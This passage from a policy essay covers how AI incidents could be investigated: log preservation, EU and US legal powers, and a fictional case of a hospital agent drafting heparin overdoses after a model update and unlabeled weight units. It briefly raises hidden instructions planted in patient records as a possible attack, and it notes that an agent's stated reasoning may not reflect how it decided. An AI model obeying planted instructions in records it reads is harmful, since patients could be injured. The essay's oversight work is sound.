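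Reruns have limits, because a web page the agent read may have changed since, and a rerun can't restore the state of a live system unless someone recorded it. The agent's written reasoning is useful for forming theories, but it doesn't always match how the model arrived at its answer.

The EU gives authorities more control than the US does. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes of an incident, but it doesn't have to wait for permission. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, EU authorities can also inspect premises unannounced, demand full access to documents and datasets, and see source code under certain conditions.

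Even so, the EU system leaves much of the investigating to the provider. The AI Act doesn't specifically require the provider of a high-risk system to report what its investigation found. The Code of Practice is stricter with developers of the most capable models, who must send a root cause analysis, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The EU's AI Office will also receive serious incident reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Having both kinds of reports in one place should make patterns easier to notice.

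The strongest objection to legal control is that AI systems are still in use when investigators would seize them. The NTSB can lock a wrecked airplane in a hangar, but seizing a hospital's software could hurt patients. Complete logs also contain many private conversations, and keeping all of them longer would expose many people to privacy risks for the sake of a few investigations.

Copying solves most of the first problem, because the hospital can keep working while investigators study the duplicate. The privacy problem is harder. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a limited default period and extending it if an investigation needs them. Logs would be kept longer where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. They would also restrict who can get an agreement that no logs are stored. That seems a fair compromise, although some evidence will still be deleted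 before anyone notices a failure.

Of the six practices, AI investigations need this one most, and it most clearly requires new law. A small first step could be a duty to preserve evidence, like the one airlines already have. It would require AI companies to suspend deletion and keep the model version available as soon as they learn of a serious incident. This duty would be useful even if Congress never created an investigation board, because the company's own engineers, the courts and the FBI would need the same records.

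### An invented example: an agent at 11 hospitals

The following case is fictional. A software company sells 11 American hospitals an AI agent that reads patients' records and drafts orders for heparin, a blood thinner. The agent runs on a model from a large developer, and a pharmacist approves each order.

On Monday evening, one hospital reports that two patients are bleeding seriously after receiving more than twice the correct dose. At 6 am on Tuesday, a second hospital reports a death. A pharmacist at a third has caught the same mistake in time. The agent is still in use at all 11 hospitals.

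California's and New York's laws might not require anyone to report this. The hospitals and the software company haven't trained a frontier model. The model's developer has, but a wrong dose that a pharmacist approved may not count as losing control of the model. EU law might not require a report either. If the agent were a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights and leave injuries to other rules. For systems that Article 73 covers in full, draft EU guidance would pass the provider's duties to the hospital if the provider didn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. In this example, the hospitals call because they want help.

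The case easily passes the launch test. A patient has died, the same failure has appeared at three hospitals, and more patients could be getting the wrong dose right now. The evidence could also soon be lost, because the software company deletes its logs after seven days and the developer, under their agreement, stores nothing.

The leader takes seven of the eight specialists and leaves the training specialist on standby, since nothing yet points to training. There is no single scene, so the team splits up. The medical and human performance specialists go to the hospital where the patient died. The leader goes with the log and agent software specialists to the software company, which has the only complete logs. The model specialist goes to the developer. The security and tools specialists work remotely.

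The leader's first decisions are:

1. Tell all 11 hospitals what the team knows and support an immediate return to manual orders. The hospitals decide, and the leader doesn't ask them to wait for copies.
2. Have the software company suspend log deletion, and have the developer keep both the current and the previous model version available.
3. Allow no repairs to the agent until the team has a copy of it.
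4. Treat an attack as possible, tell the FBI, and have the security specialist look for hidden instructions in the patients' records.
5. Admit the software company, the developer, the affected hospitals and the supplier of the hospitals' records system as parties, with one coordinator each.

| Time since the Tuesday call | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | The duty officer connects the death with Monday's report |
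| 1 hour | Managers apply the launch test and send the team; the leader phones the companies |
| 2 hours | The hospitals have switched to manual orders and are checking every patient on heparin; the software company has suspended deletion |
| 4 hours | Remote specialists receive the first logs, without patients' names |
| 8 hours | The security specialist has found no sign of an attack so far; the software company warns customers who use its other medication products |
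| 12 hours | Specialists are on site and interviewing pharmacists; the leader opens the investigation with the parties by video |
| 18 hours | The model specialist starts the first reruns |
| 22 hours | The groups report facts to one another, without discussing the cause |
| 24 hours | A spokesperson briefs the press, after the hospitals have spoken to the families |

By then the team has learned of two changes made over the weekend. The software company had switched to a new model version, and the records supplier had begun sending patients' weights in pounds instead of kilograms, without labeling the unit. Heparin doses depend on weight, and a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the second change would explain the size of the overdose.

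The model specialist reruns the fatal order 100 times on each version. The new version drafts the overdose 90 times, compared with 10 for the old version, which stops and flags the weight as questionable in its other 90 runs. When the specialist labels the weight as pounds, both versions get the dose right every time.

The reruns suggest that the model update and the records system's missing label both mattered. A team that looked at only one of the two systems would probably have blamed only that system's fault. The reruns don't explain why pharmacists at two hospitals approved the orders, so the human performance specialist has to find out whether their screens showed the patient's weight.

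This timeline is weakest in the second hour, when the leader can ask the software company to stop deleting its logs but, without powers like the NTSB's, cannot order it to. If the company's lawyers took a week to agree, the records from the first night after the changes would already be gone.
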